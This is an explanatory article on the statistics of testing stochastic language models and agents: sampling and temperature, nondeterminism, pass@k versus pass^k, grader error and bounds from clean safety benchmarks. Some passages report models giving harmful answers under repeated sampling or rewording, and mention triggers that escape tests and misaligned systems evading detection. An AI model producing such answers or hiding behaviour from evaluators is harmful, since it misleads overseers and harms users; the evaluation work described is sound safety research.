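# Stochastic AI Behaviour and What a Single Accurate Test Can and Cannot Reveal

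## What one test result can show about a system that varies

A system is stochastic if chance affects what it does, so that two runs on the same input can end differently. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are stochastic. So are the agents that developers build on them, which carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or changing files. Companies and researchers test these systems for many kinds of failure, from a wrong answer to a deleted database. They usually want to know how often the system will fail once many people use it, but they have to estimate this from a limited number of runs, and sometimes from only one.

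Testers do not always allow for variation in a system's output. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of statistical methods for AI testing, observes that evaluators often treat language models as deterministic functions, which always return the same output for the same input. Grading errors, such as judging a harmful answer harmless, are a separate problem. Even a tester with a perfect grader would have only a sample of the system's behaviour, and would have to use probability to infer how the system behaves in general.

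### Runs, contexts and failure probability

A *run* is one execution of a system on one input, with one outcome. An *accurate test* records without error whether a given run was a failure. The *context* of a run is everything that affects it apart from the system's random draws and its weights (the numbers set by training and fixed during use). It includes the prompt, the earlier conversation, the date, the available tools, any stored memory and the hardware. The *failure probability*, written p, is the chance that a run drawn from a stated distribution of contexts is a failure. The chance of failure within one particular context, written q, may be higher or lower than p, which is the average of q over the distribution.

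The word "stated" matters in that definition because p depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs and gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. One tester chooses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. A second tester chooses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy on that mix would be 90.7%. Both testers recorded every outcome correctly. Their failure rates of 6% and 14%, and the German figure of 9.3%, are all correct values of p for the same program, each for a different mix of animals.

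### How a language model produces one answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, giving a token with score u a probability proportional to e^u. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next word.

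The model builds a complete answer from many such draws, each of which depends on the ones before. In the textbook's example, the model picks "all" with probability 0.44 and then "the" with probability 0.77, so it continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77). The number of possible answers multiplies over several hundred tokens, and an unlikely word near the beginning can change everything after it.

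Developers adjust the randomness of the output with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a temperature of 1 does not change the probabilities. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token. In principle this makes it deterministic, but in practice repeated runs at temperature zero can still differ. A low temperature does not make a system safe. If "all" were the first word of a harmful answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would raise the chance of starting that answer from 44% to 95%.

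Commercial systems work in the same way, with some refinements. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in 2025 by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes how the model computes a probability for each possible next word, leaves out the least likely words, and chooses at random from the rest. The remaining words typically account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability.

One answer is one draw from a distribution over answers. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda from a group of mostly social scientists, concludes that researchers should measure the distribution itself. It asks them to report at least the number of draws, the temperature and the spread of responses, rather than just the most common response.

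### Randomness and unobserved context

Apart from random draws, outcomes can also vary because some part of the context changed that the tester neither observed nor deliberately varied. A common example is the system prompt, which is text that a chatbot's operator places before whatever the user types, usually without showing it to the user. Jurafsky and Martin note that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. An operator who edits the system prompt changes the context of every later run, even for users who type exactly what they typed the day before.

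Anthropic's account of its problems in August and September 2025 contains less obvious cases. A routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 (0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour) to servers intended for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. Users could not tell which server had handled their request. A second fault made the program that selects tokens return wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a machine processes together). It also depended on seemingly unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The company wrote that the complaints together "looked like random, inconsistent degradation", although each problem had a definite cause in the context in which the model ran.

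Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, each of which affected a different slice of users on a different schedule. One change was meant to discard the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. A tester who ran a thousand fresh sessions without leaving any of them idle for an hour would not have triggered this bug.

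A tester with a single result cannot tell which kind of variation produced it. Suppose the system runs once in a context drawn at random from the distribution. The probability of failure is then the average of q over all contexts, which is p. Because the outcome is either pass or fail, p fully determines its distribution, however q varies between contexts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmark scores, which is that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

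### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

If an accurate test records a failure, then failure is possible in that context, however many later tests pass. The result does not show how likely failure is, because q could be 100% or one in a million. Wiesbrock therefore warns against calling an image classifier defective because it once mistook a panda for a gibbon; if it errs in one case out of 10,000, its owner may be satisfied. A single success likewise shows that success is possible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, remarks that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model had solved an important open problem.

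A single pass proves much less than a single failure. It rules out only that the system was certain to fail in that context. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that a system never fails and that it fails 1% of the time. The first kind of system always passes and the second passes with probability 0.99, so after one pass the probabilities of the two hypotheses are 50.25% and 49.75%. One failure would have ruled out the first hypothesis.

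More passes carry more weight, and the arithmetic is short. Runs are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance that n independent runs all pass is

(1 − p)^n.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses the same rule for repeated success on one task. If a single attempt succeeds with probability θ, then k attempts all succeed with probability θ^k. If the chance p that a run fails is 1%, one run passes 99% of the time, ten runs all pass 90% of the time and 100 runs all pass 37% of the time. A tester should expect one failure in 100 runs on average, yet more than a third of testers would see none. The chance of seeing no failures is about 37% whenever p is small and the number of runs n equals 1/p, because (1 − p)^n is then close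 to e^(−np), and e^(−1) is about 0.37.

The rule also applies within a single answer. Suppose each of 500 tokens has a one-in-a-thousand chance of derailing the text beyond recovery. Then only about 61% of answers (0.999^500) would avoid this. Real models do better, partly because, as Anthropic notes, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Still, small risks add up over many tokens, which is why developers take care with very improbable ones.

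A failure too rare to show up in testing can still occur many times once a system is widely used. Suppose the probability of failure, p, is 10^−4, or one in 10,000 runs. A tester who carries out 1,000 independent runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If people then use the system a million times, with the same mix of contexts, it will fail about 100 times (usually between 80 and 120 if the runs are independent).

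The expected number of failures is n times p whether or not the runs are independent, but the formula for the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, requires independence, which real systems can lack. In the 2025 incident the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. Failures were therefore concentrated among some users, while most had none. As a result, repeated passes from one user were weaker evidence about everyone else than the formula would suggest.

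### Two systems that fail equally often

An extreme case shows the difference between the two sources of variation most clearly. System A fails on 1% of runs in every context. System B always fails in 1% of contexts and never fails in the others. Both have a 1% probability of failure over the distribution of contexts. The table shows the results a tester should expect from different ways of allocating the runs.

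| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One context, one run | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 1% of the time |
| One context, 1,000 runs | About 10 failures | No failures (99% of the time) or 1,000 failures (1% of the time) |
| 1,000 contexts, one run each | About 10 failures | About 10 failures |
| 100 contexts, ten runs each | About 10 failures, mostly in different contexts | Usually zero, one or two contexts that fail all ten times |

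When the tester repeats one context 1,000 times, A produces ten failures, give or take about three. B also averages ten failures across all the testers who might try this, but 99% of them see no failures and the other 1% see only failures. When the tester instead runs 1,000 randomly chosen contexts once each, the systems are indistinguishable. The probability of seeing any given number of failures is the same for both, and this would remain true with a million contexts.

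Repeating a test in one context can also make a tester too confident about the others. If the tester picks a context at random and runs it n times, the probability that every run passes is the average of (1 − q)^n over contexts. This is 0.99^n for A, which falls to 37% at 100 runs, but 99% for B at any n. Other systems fall between these extremes, with failure probabilities that vary more gently across contexts. Tironi and colleagues describe such variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.1 and 9.9, it describes a system that almost never fails in most contexts and fails fairly often in a few, with an average of 1%. The chance of 100 passes in a row in one randomly chosen context is then about 78%. The average of (1 − q)^n can never be lower than (1 − p)^n, because x^n is convex for x between 0 and 1. A tester who repeats a single context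 and applies the formula to the whole distribution will therefore tend to overrate a clean record, although the formula remains correct for the q of that context.

A standard identity in statistics, the law of total variance, puts a number on the difference. For single runs in randomly chosen contexts,

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

The left side is the total variance of the outcomes. Var(q) measures how much the failure probability differs between contexts, and E[q(1 − q)] is the average randomness within a context. Systems A and B have the same total variance, 0.0099, but all of A's is within contexts and all of B's is between them. Wang applies the identity to benchmark questions, calling the between-question part data variance and the within-question part prediction variance, and notes that nobody can observe the data variance by rerunning the same questions. A model that deterministically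 gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right will get the same 50 right every time. On a fresh set of 100 questions from the same source, its score would typically move by about five.

Real systems show both kinds of variation, in proportions that their overall scores do not reveal. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, compares two tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each individual table problem than on each logic problem, but their results differed more from one table problem to another, which puts the table task nearer to system B. Temperature also changes the proportions. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning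 about computer code, differences between questions dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and randomness within questions dominated at 0.8, while the total variation stayed about the same. This is to be expected, because lowering the temperature moves a model towards always giving the same result in a given context.

A and B are very different for the people who use them. Someone whose run of A has failed can try again and will succeed 99% of the time. Trying again with B is useless, but an operator who finds out which contexts are bad can block them or warn users away. A's failure probability is the same for every mix of contexts, whereas B's equals the share of bad contexts in the mix. If those contexts make up 1% of the tests and 20% of actual use, B will fail 20 times as often in use as in the tests, even though every test was accurate. If the bad contexts share a trigger (a feature that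 switches the system into different behaviour) and no test includes it, B will pass every test.

Repeating a test therefore measures q in one context, while varying it estimates p across many. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks do both, running identical tasks several times and systematically changing the inputs and the environment. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the sources of variation further, into question difficulty, wording and run-to-run variability, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes in an agent's plan.

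With a fixed budget, the choice between repeating and varying affects how precisely the tester can estimate p. If the tester runs N randomly chosen contexts K times each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

(Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K) / N.

Repeating runs in the same context shrinks only the second term. With 100 contexts and ten runs in each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is 0.3 percentage points for A and 1.0 for B. For B, the nine repeat runs in each context add no information, so the 1,000 runs measure p no more precisely than one run per context would. One run in each of 1,000 contexts would give a standard error of 0.3 points for both systems, so a tester who cares only about p does best to use each context once.

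Running each context once doesn't show which kind of system it is, but a few more runs can. After running 1,000 contexts once each, the tester will have about ten failures with either system and can rerun each of those ten contexts once. With system A, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will pass, whereas with system B all ten will fail again. This works only if the tester can recreate the full context, including the parts that nobody recorded. When Anthropic investigated the idle-session bug in Claude Code, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A tester who reran a failed session under those conditions would probably have seen it pass and could easily have attributed the original failure to chance.

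## Asking the same question, or setting the same task, many times

To measure how likely a system is to fail in a given context, a tester has to run it in that context more than once. Researchers have repeated ordinary questions, harmful requests and long agent tasks, in some cases 10,000 times each.

### Different answers at temperature zero

In principle, a model at temperature zero should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test of this. Staff at the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first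 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits of each number, so the order in which they add up a list can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits has to round 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, the total is still 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In the article's more extreme example, a program shuffled eight numbers with a true sum of zero 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. A language model computes each token's score from very long sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

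The order in which the numbers are added can change with the batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics chip can add one request's sum from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many programmers instead blame the chip's cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

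The answers differ because the context includes other users' requests, which vary and which the tester cannot see. No random draw is involved. Someone who sent the prompt 1,000 times to an otherwise idle server, one request at a time, could get 1,000 identical answers and still get a different one when the server is busier.

The company fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. In attention, for example, the new code always cuts a list of 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual code chooses the number of pieces that keeps all the cores busy. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The repeatable software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with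 the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one.

On a fully repeatable system, the failure probability q in any given context is either zero or one. A single accurate test shows which, and further runs of the same prompt add no information. The result holds as long as the weights, software and hardware stay the same, since a different chip or software version may round differently. It does not extend to a prompt that differs by even one comma. A repeatable system is an extreme version of system B in the previous section, and a tester who wants to know p still has to try many different prompts.

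A result at temperature zero also reveals little about how a model behaves at the higher temperatures many operators use. Testers cannot always choose the temperature, because reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) do not let users set it, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Anyone testing these models has to accept variation from random draws as well as from rounding.

### Ten thousand answers to each harmful request

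A much larger experiment shows how much a single answer can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. One was for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers put each request to five small open-weight models 10,000 times at temperature 1, and once with greedy decoding (temperature zero). A separate model, trained as a grader, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

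| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers rose from five to about 230. With few samples per request, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

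The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so repetition alone may not account for the whole rise. The second column gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, which is easy to misread as a failure rate. That share grows with the number of samples for any model that can fail. If each of the 313 requests had a failure probability of one in 7,400, then 10,000 samples would produce at least one harmful answer for 74% of them (1 − e^(−10,000/7,400)). The average failure rate would be only 0.0135%, far below the 1.6% from greedy decoding. Llama's real failure probabilities surely vary more between requests, but the table alone does not show whether the model does more harm on average at temperature 1 than at zero. It does show that a request the model refuses once may still have a failure probability of one in a thousand. Even 10,000 samples leave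 some requests poorly measured. If exactly one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000.

Each of these figures also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, and used a sampling shortcut to estimate the failure probability of each paraphrase. For a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. When the request was reworded to ask how such beliefs can be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. That was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording will have made less difference. But changes by several powers of ten were common enough that 10,000 repeats of one wording are a poor guide to what users will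 meet when they ask in their own words.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, turned repeated sampling into a standard procedure called APST. The idea comes from electronics, where engineers use heat, voltage or vibration to reveal faults sooner. In APST the stress is mainly a higher temperature setting. Broadwater gave GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. For every model, fewer prompts received only safe answers than in the three-answer test.

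That last result was almost inevitable, because each extra run gives a prompt another chance to fail. But the expected failure rate over the 90 prompts is the same with one run per prompt as with 100, so a shallow test gives a noisier estimate of the average without tending to make it too low. The deeper test adds a separate estimate of q for each prompt, which three runs cannot provide.

Raising the temperature did not reliably make language models fail more often. In a preliminary study of one model, Gemma 3N, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, the failure rates of three models hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and that of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to 3%. The 9,000 answers that each model gave at temperature 0 also provide less evidence than 9,000 independent answers would, because repeated answers to one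 prompt at that setting are often nearly identical. Broadwater accounted for this by treating prompts, rather than single answers, as the units when computing confidence intervals.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Both experiments used a language model to grade the answers, so neither had an accurate test in the sense of the previous section. When failures are rare, even a few grading errors can distort the results. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on about 198 of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests, or 63%, which is almost exactly the 63.9% in the table for Qwen2.5-7B.

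The Olmo row is evidence against so simple an explanation. If the grader raised false alarms at the same rate for every model, Olmo would also have come out at 63% or more, but its figure was 17.9%. A common false-alarm rate could hardly exceed two in 100,000, because that rate alone would produce Olmo's whole figure. At that rate, false alarms would affect about 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and, allowing for overlap, about 68% of the requests would still need a truly harmful answer to bring the total to 74%. But the rate may differ between models, because some may write more rambling or half-compliant answers at temperature 1, and those are harder to grade. The agreement between the researchers' sampling shortcut and their brute-force counts does not show how common false alarms were, because the same grader judged both.

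False alarms and missed failures have very different effects. If the grader misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured failure rate is

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful answers (m = 10%) and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones (f = 1 in 10,000). If the true rate of harmful answers, q, is 10%, the measured rate is 9.0%, which is close enough for most purposes. If q is 1 in 100,000, the measured rate is 10.9 in 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged answers are harmless. A grader that is good enough for a benchmark score can therefore be useless for measuring rare failures. When few answers are flagged, someone can fairly easily read them all to remove the false alarms. Finding the harmful answers that the grader missed would require reading the unflagged ones, and Angell and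 colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

A grader can also apply its labels perfectly and leave open what counts as a failure. Broadwater's grader sorted answers into categories, and the choice of categories changed the comparison between Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B at temperature zero:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B |
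|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Depending on the definition of failure, Gemma fails 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS. Most of GPT-OSS's failures under the broadest definition are gibberish, which would annoy a user but is a different problem from helping a fraudster.

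### From small models to current ones

The percentages from Angell and colleagues' experiment are almost useless for estimating the risk in a model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. They range from 17.9% to 99.5% across five small models, so the result for one small model cannot even be applied to another. The smallest model did worst and the newest, Olmo 3, did best, which suggests that larger and newer models may do better, but the five differ in too many ways to establish a trend. None of them is a reasoning model, and the researchers tested only single questions with no follow-up. Companies that sell access to large models often add filters that check requests and answers separately, but the experiment used none.

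Some of the reasoning does carry over. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so no answer is strictly impossible unless the operator discards the least likely tokens. In practice, though, the probability can be negligible. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. If a billion people each made that request once, there would be about a 0.5% chance that any of them got a harmful answer. For test design, it is more useful to know that one refusal cannot distinguish a prompt with q of 5 in a trillion from one with q of one in a thousand, whatever the size of the model.

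Repeating the full experiment on a current model would take 3.13 million answers. Broadwater estimated that generating and grading one answer takes about 1,800 tokens, which would make 5.6 billion tokens in all. Reasoning models would need more, because their reasoning makes each answer longer.

### Agents that succeed once and agents that succeed every time

With agents, a run is one attempt at a whole task, such as changing a hotel booking or adding a feature to a program. Software usually checks the final state of the database or the code. Researchers summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs on the same task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with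 a simulated customer-service desk, where one language model plays the customer and another must serve it within the company's rules.

If q is the chance of failure on a task, and E stands for the average over tasks, then

pass@k = 1 − E[q^k] and pass^k = E[(1 − q)^k].

For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, a tester can calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, the estimate is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

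The average success rate does not determine either measure. The table compares three imaginary agents that all succeed in 90% of runs.

| Success on individual tasks | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | Over 99.99% |
| Half the tasks never fail, half succeed 80% of the time | 58% | Over 99.99% |
| 90% of tasks never fail, 10% always fail | 90% | 90% |

When success is equally likely on every task, the probability of eight consecutive successes is 0.9^8, or 43%. For the agent in the second row, it is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 58%. As failures become more concentrated in particular tasks, pass^k rises, while pass@k falls because retrying does not help on a task the agent cannot do.

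Real agents' successes and failures have always clustered by task to some extent. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of the same task, was about 25%. People often cite this drop as a sign of unreliability, which it is, but pass^8 would have been only 2% if every task had been equally hard.

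Agents in 2026 are more capable but still far from consistent on many tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. It completed 241 tasks all 20 times, failed 106 all 20 times, and had mixed results on the other 160. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs and had mixed results on most tasks. It completed 93.9% of tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. The software reset the database before each run, so one run could not affect the next. However, a language model played the customer and could phrase its replies differently from run to run, so part of the variation may come from the customer rather than the agent.

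*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks, used eight runs per task. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, reports results for five runs per task. The next table compares some of their figures with those of Li and colleagues.

| Benchmark and model | k | One run | All k runs | At least one of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
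| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| *OpenGameEval*, Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 65.5% | 48.8% | 80.4% |

Which model is better can depend on how repeated attempts are scored. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 programming tasks, five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned it all five times on 15 tasks and Opus on only nine. A programmer who reviews several attempts and keeps the best would look at how many tasks a model completed at least once, while a company whose agent issues refunds unattended should look at how many it completed every time, since, as *APIFlow-Bench*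 (2026) points out, an agent that changes real systems cannot retry without consequences.

A high pass@k can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% but a pass^3 of 77.1% in one set-up. The gap is not always large. On the 467 tasks of *APIFlow-Bench*, which involve long chains of calls to other software, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when they had to succeed five times in a row instead of once. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower.

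Rabanser and colleagues found a different pattern for model size. They ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, at temperature zero where they could set it. They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With only five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average, so the measure slightly overstates consistency. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task, which adds variation. Since the two projects used different tasks and models, it is too early to state a general rule about size.

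In agent tests, a wrong answer key may cause a correct agent to fail a task every time, and repeated runs will make the task look too hard for the agent. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them. On the 26 that remained, accuracy rose markedly but consistency did not reliably improve. Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to catch such errors in advance with a system that accepts a new task only if its author's own solution gets full marks and the unchanged code gets none.

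### Dividing a budget between repeats and new prompts

The previous section split the variance of a single result, p(1 − p), into a between-prompt part, Var(q), and a within-prompt part, E[q(1 − q)]. Anyone can work out this split from a published table of pass^k. Pass^2 is the average of (1 − q)², and the variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

Var(q) = pass^2 − (pass^1)².

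In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeed in 44% of runs, which gives each a total variance of about 0.25. Their pass^2 figures are 0.29 and 0.33, so the between-task variance is about 0.10 for Astra and 0.14 for Sol, roughly 40% and 55% of the total. Sol's failures are more concentrated in particular tasks, which is why it has the higher pass^8 and the lower pass@8. The between-task share is nearly 60% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

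Differences between questions can account for even more of the variance in ordinary question-and-answer tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to differences between questions and 2.7% to prompt wording. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Paraphrasing has a much larger effect on harmful requests. An average over many questions can stay steady while results on individual prompts shift a great deal, and a low failure rate has far more room to multiply than an accuracy of 84%.

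The previous section's advice to use each context once when only p matters assumes that new prompts cost nothing. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule, on the same assumption, for measurements of model responses in general. In practice, new prompts are often expensive. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineers had to write each task and solve it themselves, and the median solution changed 471 lines of code. If a new prompt costs r times as much as a run, the number of repeats that gives the most precise estimate for the money is

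K = √(r × E[q(1 − q)] / Var(q)).

Suppose adding a task costs as much as 100 runs, the budget equals 11,200 runs, and the agent's results vary as GPT-6 Astra's did on the auditing tasks. The formula gives about 12 runs per task. The tester can afford 100 tasks with 12 runs each, for a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Spending the same money on 110 tasks with one run each would give a standard error of 4.7 points. If the tasks were free, 11,200 of them with one run each would reduce the error to 0.5 points.

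The answer also changes when the tester only wants to know how a model does on one fixed list of questions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) explains that the between-question part shrinks as the tester covers more of the list and vanishes once the tester has run every question. After that, only repeats can make the score more precise. This precision does not extend to the wider range of prompts that users will send.

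Tasks need not all get the same number of runs, either. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, repeat only selected tasks and use disagreements between the repeats to limit the possible error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 1,100 answers per model configuration, their method gave narrower confidence intervals than simple random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. An older method, Neyman allocation, gives each question runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For the imaginary agent that never fails on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, ten runs on each of a fixed list of 100 tasks would give a standard error of 0.9 points. Using all 1,000 runs on the 50 uncertain tasks would reduce it to 0.6.

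The tester does not know in advance which tasks those are. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, therefore suggests running every question a few times in a small pilot before allocating the remaining runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a small pilot can be noisy enough to make the result worse than if every question had been run equally often. This approach handles rare failures especially poorly. A task that fails 1% of the time will pass all five runs of a five-run pilot 95% of the time. Its measured standard deviation is then zero, and the method gives it no further runs.

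## A safety benchmark that finds no failures

In a typical safety benchmark, the tester gives the model each of a few hundred harmful requests once. AdvBench, a widely used example, has 520 requests. Suppose a model refuses all 520 and the grader makes no mistakes. The observed failure rate is zero, but the failure probability p for requests of this kind may well be higher.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

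If the runs are independent, a model with failure probability p gives a clean result on n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 520 this is only 0.5%, so a tester who sees no failures has good reason to think that p is lower than 1%. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

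For 520 prompts the answer is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for error at the upper end, and its upper limit would be 0.71%.)

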